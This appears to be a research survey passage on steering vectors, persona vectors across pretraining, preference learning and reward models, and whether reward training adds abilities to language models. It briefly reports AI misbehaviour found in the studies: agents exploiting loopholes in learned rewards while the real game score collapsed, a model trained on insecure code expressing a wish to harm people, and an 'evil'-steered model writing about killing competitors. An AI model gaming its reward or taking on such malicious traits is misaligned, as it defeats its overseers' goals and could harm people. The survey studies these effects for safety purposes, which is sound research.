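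Mini and colleagues computed the *cheese vector* from a single pair of images. They ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They did this at a layer with 32,768 activations, about halfway through the network. Then they subtracted the vector from that layer's activations at every step as the mouse moved. At the starting square this must work, because it restores the activations of the maze without cheese. It isn't guaranteed to work once the mouse has moved, but across 100 mazes it still made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the junction.

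Adding the cheese vector had no effect. If the vector encoded how strongly the network favours cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues examined closely, subtracting the vector had about the same effect as hiding the cheese, though a few mazes differed. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. It seems to encode mainly that there is cheese at a certain place, which would explain why adding it has no effect when the cheese is already visible.

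A second vector, for the top right corner, had the reverse problem. Mini and colleagues built it by editing a maze so that a path led further into the corner, then subtracting the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the edited one. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

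#### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found eleven whose positive values follow the cheese when it moves. To check that these channels influence behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

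A test over every open square gave a weaker result. Swapping in activations from a random maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the other maze had its cheese in the same position. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. The first difference is in the expected direction, but the cheese's position accounts for less of the original channels' effect than the 40% figure suggests.

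The most striking experiment changed one number. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the eleven channels to 5.5, at the grid position matching a square of their choice, and the mouse often went towards that square. They measured success by the probability of walking straight to the target, corrected for the length of the path:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

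where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$ of a path with $t$ steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are probabilities per step. A mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps completes the path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 about 2.6%. It may still arrive after some wandering, which this measure does not count.

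The edits worked least well for squares far from the route between the start and the top right corner, though they still made the mouse more likely to reach those squares. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

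Steering works on the maze agent, so it doesn't require broad pretraining. Learning one game gave the network behaviour to redirect and internal signals that a researcher can find and use. But the cheese vector stands for an object at a particular place on a map. Steering vectors for language models are supposed to capture much more general things, such as a disposition to flatter people on any topic, and a maze network has no counterpart to that.

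### Character traits across pretraining

Steering vectors of this general kind are called persona vectors, after Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which describes patterns of activity that control a language model's character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when in pretraining such vectors start to work. They used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens of training text, with nine in the first 100 billion. The four traits they tested were evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

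A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it 100 prompts to continue for each trait. Each prompt began by describing a man called Alex as either malicious or kind, and ended with the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash. A separate language model scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They averaged the activations over the words the model had generated and took the difference between the averages for the two versions of Alex.

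Activations change a lot in size during pretraining, which would make a fixed multiple of $v$ a strong push at one checkpoint and a weak one at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore set the strength relative to $\mu$, the average length of the model's activation vectors at that layer:

$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, $v = (3,-1)$ has a length of about 3.16. If $\mu$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.5, steering adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction, and $(2,2)$ becomes about $(3.9,1.4)$. For three of the traits on OLMo-3, $c$ was 0.5, so steering added a vector half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a large change.

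The first usable vectors appeared at about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. That is equivalent to 130,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, so by any ordinary standard the model had already had broad pretraining. The result shows that a language model can be steered long before its training is complete, but it is no reason to expect the same of a small model trained on a narrow set of texts.

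The checkpoint at 21 billion tokens was asked to continue a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them, and soon drifted into vague talk of killing and maiming. The steered passage scored 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence. Steering for humour was much weaker at this stage. One steered answer about refrigerators, a muddled exchange over whether the thing is a freezer or an icebox, scored 39.6.

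Adding any large vector might make a half-trained model produce strange text, so the researchers ran two controls at five checkpoints. In one, they added a random vector of the same length. In the other, they added a vector computed from the same continuations after randomly shuffling the labels for which ones showed the trait. Neither control raised the trait scores much, and the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of the controls, so disturbance alone did not produce the apparent traits.

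#### What the earliest checkpoint can show

The method can fail even when the model already represents the trait. At the earliest checkpoints, no continuations passed the filter because they were incoherent or did not express the trait, so there was nothing to average. But a model might distinguish cruel from kind behaviour in text it reads before it can write a coherent sentence about either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge this and call their emergence times "lower bounds", but 0.22% is an upper bound on when the representation appeared, because it may have appeared earlier.

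One could avoid the problem by giving every checkpoint the same finished texts and recording its activations on them. But as with probes, differences in wording alone could then separate the two sets, so the experiment would need a baseline at step 0, which the 17 checkpoints do not include. It would also need a measure of steering that doesn't depend on fluent output, such as the change in the probability of one answer relative to another.

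Fluency was only a precondition, though. At some checkpoints, few continuations passed the filter, yet the vectors were as effective as those from much later checkpoints. Effectiveness also varied greatly by trait. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked on OLMo-3 even at the end of pretraining.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* reports that steering towards emotions improved only at later checkpoints. This need not contradict the early onset of the evil vector, since the two experiments steered different models towards different things, and in both the onset depended on what the model was steered towards. The results differ more in when the vectors changed. Steering towards emotions began to work at about the time the vectors changed substantially, whereas the OLMo-3 vectors kept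 changing after they already worked.

#### Early vectors in the finished model

The earliest vectors on OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. This is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is still a large change, since only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction.

Even so, the early vectors steered the finished assistant after its later training on instructions, preferences and tasks with checkable answers. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had more effect. Later training on example answers reduced the effect only for impoliteness, and training on preferred and rejected answers reduced it for evil and sycophancy.

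A comparison at the final pretraining checkpoint partly explains how such different directions can have the same effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built the evil vector in three ways, from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised evil scores on all three kinds of text. The average increases were between 10 and 13 points on the 100-point scale, from a baseline of 1.6, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories, 3.7 points, was not statistically significant. Apparently many different directions can raise evil scores, so a vector can work well without being close to the one a researcher would extract later.

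The researchers repeated the study on Apertus, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, and found broadly the same pattern. The vectors already worked at its first available checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into pretraining. This is consistent with steering becoming possible early, but the checkpoint comes too late to confirm the 0.22% figure. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo-3.

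The vectors transferred less consistently to the finished assistant. On Apertus, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion had almost no effect on the assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training keeps the directions formed in pretraining and adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. The OLMo-3 results fit this conclusion well, but the Apertus results for evil, the trait that matters most for safety, are an exception.

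### The persona selection model

These experiments bear on a broader account of how AI assistants get their character, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim that during pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Later training then "refines the LLM's model of a certain persona which we call the Assistant". On this view, users mostly interact with that character, and its traits largely explain what the system does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and leave open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the Assistant.

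Part of their evidence is that models generalize in surprising ways. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, although the code never mentions harm. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to take on a malicious character. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same training no longer has this broad effect, presumably because the model is then following instructions. They also note that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work after later training, which suggests that the model keeps most of its internal representations.

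The persona vectors support the first claim. Directions for evil, sycophancy and rudeness exist before the model is trained to be an assistant, and in OLMo-3 they still affect the assistant afterwards. The second claim is harder to test with these vectors, because vectors for single traits would transfer whether later training selects a character that pretraining had already formed or builds a new one from familiar traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues analyze only traits and leave whole characters to future work.

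Steering also shows only that pushing along a direction is enough to change what the assistant writes. To test whether its ordinary behaviour depends on that direction, one would remove the direction and check whether the behaviour changes. We also can't tell from the checkpoints which texts the traits came from. That would take models pretrained on different data, for instance with and without stories about villains, and a comparison with a network trained from scratch on assistant conversations alone.

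### Separation of activations and the amount of pretraining

Full pretraining does not guarantee that steering works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat using questions with two possible answers. Each vector came from 250 pairs of activations, one for the answer that matched the behaviour and one for the other answer. Steering had a strong effect on some behaviours and a small effect on others, and on many questions it moved the model towards the answer that didn't match the behaviour. All 36 tests used the same model, so the amount of pretraining can't explain the differences.

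Braun found two properties of the activations that predict how well steering works. One is how closely the differences between pairs align in direction. In the example with rude and polite replies, both pairs differ by $(3,-1)$, so each difference has a cosine similarity of 1 with the steering vector. Differences of $(3,5)$ and $(3,-7)$ would average to the same vector, but their mean cosine similarity with it would be only 0.44. Behaviours whose differences were more closely aligned were easier to steer, and steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on fewer questions.

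The other property is how far apart the two sets lie along the steering vector. Braun projected the activations onto it and computed

$$d' = \frac{|m^{+}-m^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(s_{+}^2+s_{-}^2\right)}},$$

where $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ are the means of the projected sets and $s_{+}^2$ and $s_{-}^2$ their variances. In steerable behaviours the sets hardly overlapped. Braun's explanation is that steering fails when no single straight direction is a good approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

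*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the test to six models from three families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets. In the two-dimensional example this is $10/4 = 2.5$. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered the correlation to 0.74.

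Some of this correlation may be built into the measurements. Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as how much the model's preference for the target answer changes per unit of $\alpha$. They do not rescale the vector to a standard length, so a longer vector changes the activations more per unit, and it also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the agreement between individual pairs and the steering vector doesn't depend on the vector's length, and it also correlated with steerability, at 0.63 to 0.82 across the six models.

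Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations from known features, where they could check whether the steering vector pointed along the correct one. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how closely the vector matched the correct direction (rank correlation 0.91), and only weakly with the number of other active features. Good separation may predict successful steering because it indicates that averaging has recovered the right direction. They stress that the results on real models are correlations. Some third factor could produce both separation and steerability.

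Separation is clearly the better guide for choosing which behaviours to steer in a given model. The OLMo-3 results also support this, because the amount of training text alone would poorly predict how well evil or humour could be steered. The evil vector worked after 13 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked after 6 trillion, more than 400 times as many.

Pretraining may still matter, because it may be what separates the activations. Both studies of separation used only finished models that had been trained further after pretraining, so they don't show how separation develops. Separation alone also isn't enough for steering, because differences in wording can separate the activations of an untrained network, which has no meaningful behaviour to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai avoid the most obvious version of this problem by assigning the answer letters A and B at random, so that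 the letter can't separate the sets.

Their measurements would take little compute to repeat on the OLMo-3 checkpoints, including one with random weights. If a trait with the same separation at 13 billion and 6 trillion tokens were equally steerable at both, further pretraining would affect steering mainly through the separation it creates. If the trait were easier to steer at the later checkpoint, pretraining would also have to improve how the later layers turn the trait's direction into behaviour.

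## Learning from human preferences in games and in language

Unlike probes and steering vectors, preference learning changes a network's weights, so in principle it can start from random weights and build the behaviour it needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this with simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers added pretraining two years later, when they applied the same method to language.

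### From comparisons to a trained policy

A *policy* is a network that chooses actions, such as joystick moves in a game or the next token in a text. To train a policy from preferences, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip or declares a tie. People find it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum over clip $A$ is the clip's total reward $R(A)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two totals into the probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$:

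$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big).$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Training minimizes $-\log P$ for the choice the person made, which is 0.31 if they chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with chess ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

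Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward. The person chooses between new clips from the changed policy, the reward model learns from those choices, and the cycle repeats.

### Robots and Atari games from random weights

Christiano and colleagues started the policy from random weights. A quarter of the comparisons for the robots, and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game, showed clips from this untrained policy. The reward model also started untrained, and for the robots it had only two layers of 64 units. The paper uses the word "pretraining" for the Atari reward model, but only to mean fitting it to the early comparisons before the policy starts to learn.

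The researchers hid the true reward from the learner and used it only to measure the results. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as those of a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. The exception was a robot called Ant, where people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

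The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, the policy matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but did not reach that level. Human comparisons usually gave similar or slightly worse results than the same number from the program. In the racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true reward, because people favoured any progress towards passing another car, and a policy that explores at random rarely passes one. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

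The method also worked where no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, in under an hour, to do backflips and land upright each time.

The method worked much less well when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early behaviour, so it captured only part of what mattered later.

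Starting from a random policy also limits the behavior people can compare. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that preferences alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. These games are hard to explore, so a random policy rarely does anything worth preferring. Letting the policy first imitate an expert's recorded games helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge. Across the games, even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, made a clear difference. In Private Eye, training on preferences after imitation made the policy worse, unless the reward model also learned to rank the expert's clips above the policy's own.

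Imitating an expert is a very narrow kind of pretraining, since the recordings of the expert come from the same game. Preference learning can work from random weights if random behaviour already contains better and worse examples. Otherwise, the policy needs a better start, which a little data from the task may provide.

### The reference policy in language

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million weights. In two of the tasks, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People chose the best of four continuations, so the formula's denominator sums four exponentials. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for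 the descriptive one.

The training objective included a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy* $\rho$, the model from which preference training starts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right].$$

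The KL term is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ produces answers that are unlikely under $\rho$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy therefore takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common factor.

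Suppose $\beta=0.2$ and a good answer earns 1 more reward than every alternative. Its odds then grow by a factor of $e^{1/0.2}=e^5\approx148$. If the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.01, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.01\times148}{0.01\times148+0.99}\approx0.60.$$

If the reference policy is instead an untrained network that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability at every step, a specific 20-token answer has probability $50{,}000^{-20}\approx10^{-94}$. Multiplying by 148 raises this to about $10^{-92}$, which is still negligible. The answer would need a reward advantage of about 43, instead of 1, to reach even odds.

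Removing the penalty would change the optimum, but training would still have to find the answer, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy produces. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled outputs per training run. The chance that a uniform policy would produce our 20-token answer at least once in that many samples is about $10^{-88}$.

A tiny probability of producing one exact answer doesn't by itself prevent learning, though. With 18 possible moves, as in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, any particular sequence of 25 moves has a probability of about $10^{-31}$ under random play, yet policies still learn. Many different sequences hit the ball in Pong, and people can tell a slightly better clip from a slightly worse one. Language is more like Montezuma's Revenge than Pong in this respect, because random strings of tokens are nearly all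 equally meaningless and the first comparisons would provide almost no information.

The formula does not require $\rho$ to come from broad pretraining. A small model trained from scratch on suitable text would work if it gave good answers a reasonable probability. For open-ended requests, broad pretraining is the usual way to get such a model.

#### What the starting policy leaves in the result

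The reference policy also supplies part of what people want from the output. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A model trained for positive sentiment without the penalty wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. It wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind that people had rated lowest.

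In summarization, the choice of starting model can matter a lot even when both options are pretrained. After training on 60,000 human choices, a policy that started from plain GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. When the researchers first trained GPT-2 on example summaries, the figures after preference training were 6% and 30%. However, the copying model was accurate in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries, compared with 11 of 30 for the other model.

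In a similar case from a video game, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in the team game Bleeding Edge, and then 300 selected recordings. The goal was for the agent to run to a particular one of three launch pads. A random policy never reached any of them. After about a day of preference training, the agent reliably reached the left pad when that was the target, but reached the right pad only about 40% of the time when that was the target. Before preference training, hardly any of its successful runs to the right pad had begun on the right-hand side of the starting area, so there were almost no successes to reinforce from half the starting positions. Training the agent first to imitate its own highest-scoring runs fixed the problem.

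### The starting point of the reward model

The reward model is a separate network from the policy, so it can start from different weights. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the pretrained language model because the reward model "needs to understand language", and replaced only the final layer with a random one. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) says that reward models always require a pretrained language model.

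The difference between tasks makes this plausible. The true rewards for Christiano and colleagues' robots were simple formulas based on positions and speeds, which a tiny network can learn from a few hundred comparisons. A network that judges whether a summary is accurate has to relate the meanings of two texts. A direct test would be to train a second reward model from random weights on the same comparisons.

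Jelley and colleagues ran something close to this test in Bleeding Edge. They built one reward model on the game agent's own *embeddings*, the activations its network produces at each moment, and another on random projections of the screen image. A program supplied the preferences, ranking runs by which launch pad the agent reached and then by speed. The embedding-based model predicted preferences better at every amount of data, and exceeded 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. The model based on random projections varied a lot from run to run.

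This suggests that learned features help a reward model, but the two encoders differed in more than training. Each agent embedding had 1,024 numbers and drew on up to 32 moments of play, while each random projection had 512 numbers and came from a single image. Some of the advantage may come from covering more of the game. The agent's own architecture with random weights would have been a better control. The researchers also kept both encoders fixed, so they didn't test a reward model with all its layers trained from scratch. And the agent had learned from the same game, so the result provides little evidence about broad pretraining.

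Ibarz and colleagues, however, tried pretrained image-processing layers in their Atari reward model and got no significant improvement. They mention this only in a list of unsuccessful ideas, but it fits with Christiano and colleagues' success in training Atari reward models from scratch. Pretraining may add little where a few thousand comparisons are enough to learn the relevant features.

#### Training a fresh policy on a learned reward

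A reward model that has trained one policy successfully may be useless for training another. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful Atari runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. People who kept labelling new clips during training could correct such behaviour as it appeared.

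McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for causes. They used a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, with a program supplying 2,000 comparisons, and varied how much the original policy trained while the reward model was learning. More training made the original policy better but made new policies trained on the resulting reward model worse. They attribute this to the clips the reward model learns from. A better policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

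The effect didn't appear in a simple gridworld, where an agent moves between squares on a small map. In another gridworld, some new policies failed, and averaging five reward models removed the failures. A test in one simple environment could therefore miss the problem or suggest a remedy that doesn't work elsewhere.

Pretraining makes this less of a problem for language models, because the policy doesn't begin with clumsy behaviour. It starts as the reference policy, which also wrote the texts that people compared, and the penalty keeps it close to that policy. Ziegler and colleagues give this as one of the penalty's purposes. For the two style tasks, collecting all the comparisons before training worked as well as collecting them throughout, whereas collecting them all beforehand had failed in Pong. For summaries, however, people preferred the model trained with continually collected comparisons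 about two-thirds of the time, so pretraining doesn't remove the problem.

The best reward model can also depend on the policy it trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several Pythia and Llama language models with a set of public reward models, and no single reward model gave the best results for every language model. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy poorly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes.

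#### Biases from the starting weights

A reward model scores behaviour even before it is trained on any comparisons, and these initial scores can influence the outcome. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) showed this in a 7-by-7 gridworld. The agent did much better when the reward model's random initial weights happened to give higher scores to squares near the goal than when they gave higher scores to other squares. Training the reward model to give every visited state the same score before the first comparison made the results more consistent, though the results were averaged over only three runs.

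These biases differ from run to run when a reward model starts from random weights, but recur when it starts from a pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer. Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five relationship words and no achievement words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

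Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons in total, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but did not close. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely remove it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

They found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any instruction training. This is good evidence that the bias precedes preference training, but it doesn't show which texts are responsible, because Gemma and Llama differ in size and design as well as in data. The content of pretraining thus seems to affect which preferences a reward model ends up with, even if many kinds of pretraining would be enough to make it work.

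### Feedback from a language model

In AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, compares the outputs. One version is *constitutional AI*, in which developers write a set of principles and the model applies them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls AI feedback a major new trend and notes that early studies found it much cheaper than human feedback and about as good, or better, on benchmarks.

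This method needs a pretrained judge because the judge must read a principle, such as one that favours the less harmful answer, and apply it to two answers it has never seen, without first learning from thousands of human comparisons. An untrained network would choose at random. With enough random choices, the Bradley-Terry fit would give every answer the same reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ would then be the same for all answers, and the best policy would be the reference policy.

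One could train a judge from random weights on human comparisons, but that judge would be a reward model, and the feedback would still come from people. Many game experiments replace people with programs that compute preferences from a known score, but these programs can't be used where nobody can write the score down.

However, the policy doesn't have to be pretrained. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers also use models pretrained on images and text to compare agents' behaviour in visual environments. A robot policy could then start from random weights and learn from the pretrained model's comparisons, as long as its random behaviour included differences the model could detect.

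The judge also doesn't have to be more capable than the policy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues in which AI feedback worked even when the judge and the policy came from the same starting model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes later work suggesting that many of the reported gains may come from using a much stronger model as the judge. Both can be true, because AI feedback can work without a stronger judge even if a stronger judge accounts for much of the usual improvement.

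The same paper describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as biased but with little noise. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not a consistent bias. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, more comparisons reduced the differences that reward models had inherited from Gemma and Llama. More comparisons could instead reinforce an inherited bias if they came from a model that shared it.

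## What reward training adds to a pretrained language model

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. For mathematics and code, they often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. This can raise scores a lot, and researchers disagree about why. Some think reward training only selects and strengthens behaviour the model learned in pretraining, while others think it can add new behaviour. If the first group is right, a pretrained model already contains the good and bad behaviour of the finished one, and safety researchers could look for it there.

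The dispute is about language models, since Christiano and colleagues had already trained a simulated robot to do backflips from random weights.

### First-try accuracy and coverage

Both sides rely on a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

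A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@128 of about 92%. Training that raises its success rate to 60% increases pass@1 by 58 percentage points but pass@128 by only about 8. Training that selects among existing abilities should therefore raise pass@1 and leave pass@k about the same for large $k$, while training that adds new abilities should raise both. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1%, so this test can miss some existing abilities.

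The selection view has good evidence. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reward training raised a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts (recounted in Bangera and Gupta, 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*). Karan and Du matched the performance of reward training without any training, by resampling the pretrained model's answers according to the probability the model assigned them. Their result is hard to explain if reward training supplies the ability.

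Bangera and Gupta's own experiment is less decisive. They followed a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints of reward training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained probes to detect them, and the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout. A probe could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (AUROC 0.93) but hardly at all during the reasoning. But pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which would not be expected if reward training only selected among solutions the model could already produce. The first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of reward training, so the comparison misses any change before that.

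### Models with known pretraining data

Outsiders don't know exactly what data most pretrained models were trained on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights. The data combined mathematical text with up to three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary prose. Because each set has recognizable formatting, the researchers could tell which one a model was imitating. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to GSM8K problems.

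The smaller model switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass over these problems. Most of its gain in pass@1 came during the switch, and pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

The penalized objective from preference training doesn't require this narrowing, because its ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which preserves their original mix of formats. The narrowing presumably comes from the training process, which reinforces whatever the model samples and so makes common formats more common. When Zhao and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, the model still wrote some solutions in prose. Pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell.

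During reward training, models usually settled on the format that was most accurate after pretraining, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and switched to TinyGSM. Another model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, began with a similar mix. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its overall accuracy fell.

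The format also depended on model size. With the same pretraining data, the 1-billion-weight model settled on prose instead of the smaller model's TinyGSM code. Each model generally converged on one format, but the smaller model's format would have been a poor guide to the larger one's.

A model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved under reward training, so reward training doesn't need broad pretraining, at least for a narrow task. It still depends on what the pretraining data contains, because the data mixture largely determined which output format became dominant and how much the model improved.

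### Problems slightly beyond the model's reach

GSM8K resembles the problems that Zhao and colleagues' models had already seen, which leaves little room for new abilities. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. They then gave each model reward training on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. When testing the models, they counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

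On problems with two to ten operations, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost never solved.

The training algorithm helps explain why difficulty matters. It samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues call the range of difficulty between these extremes the model's "edge of competence". They argue that the evidence for selection, including *Echo Chamber*, comes from tasks that pretraining had already covered well, and that results on less familiar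 tasks don't contradict it.

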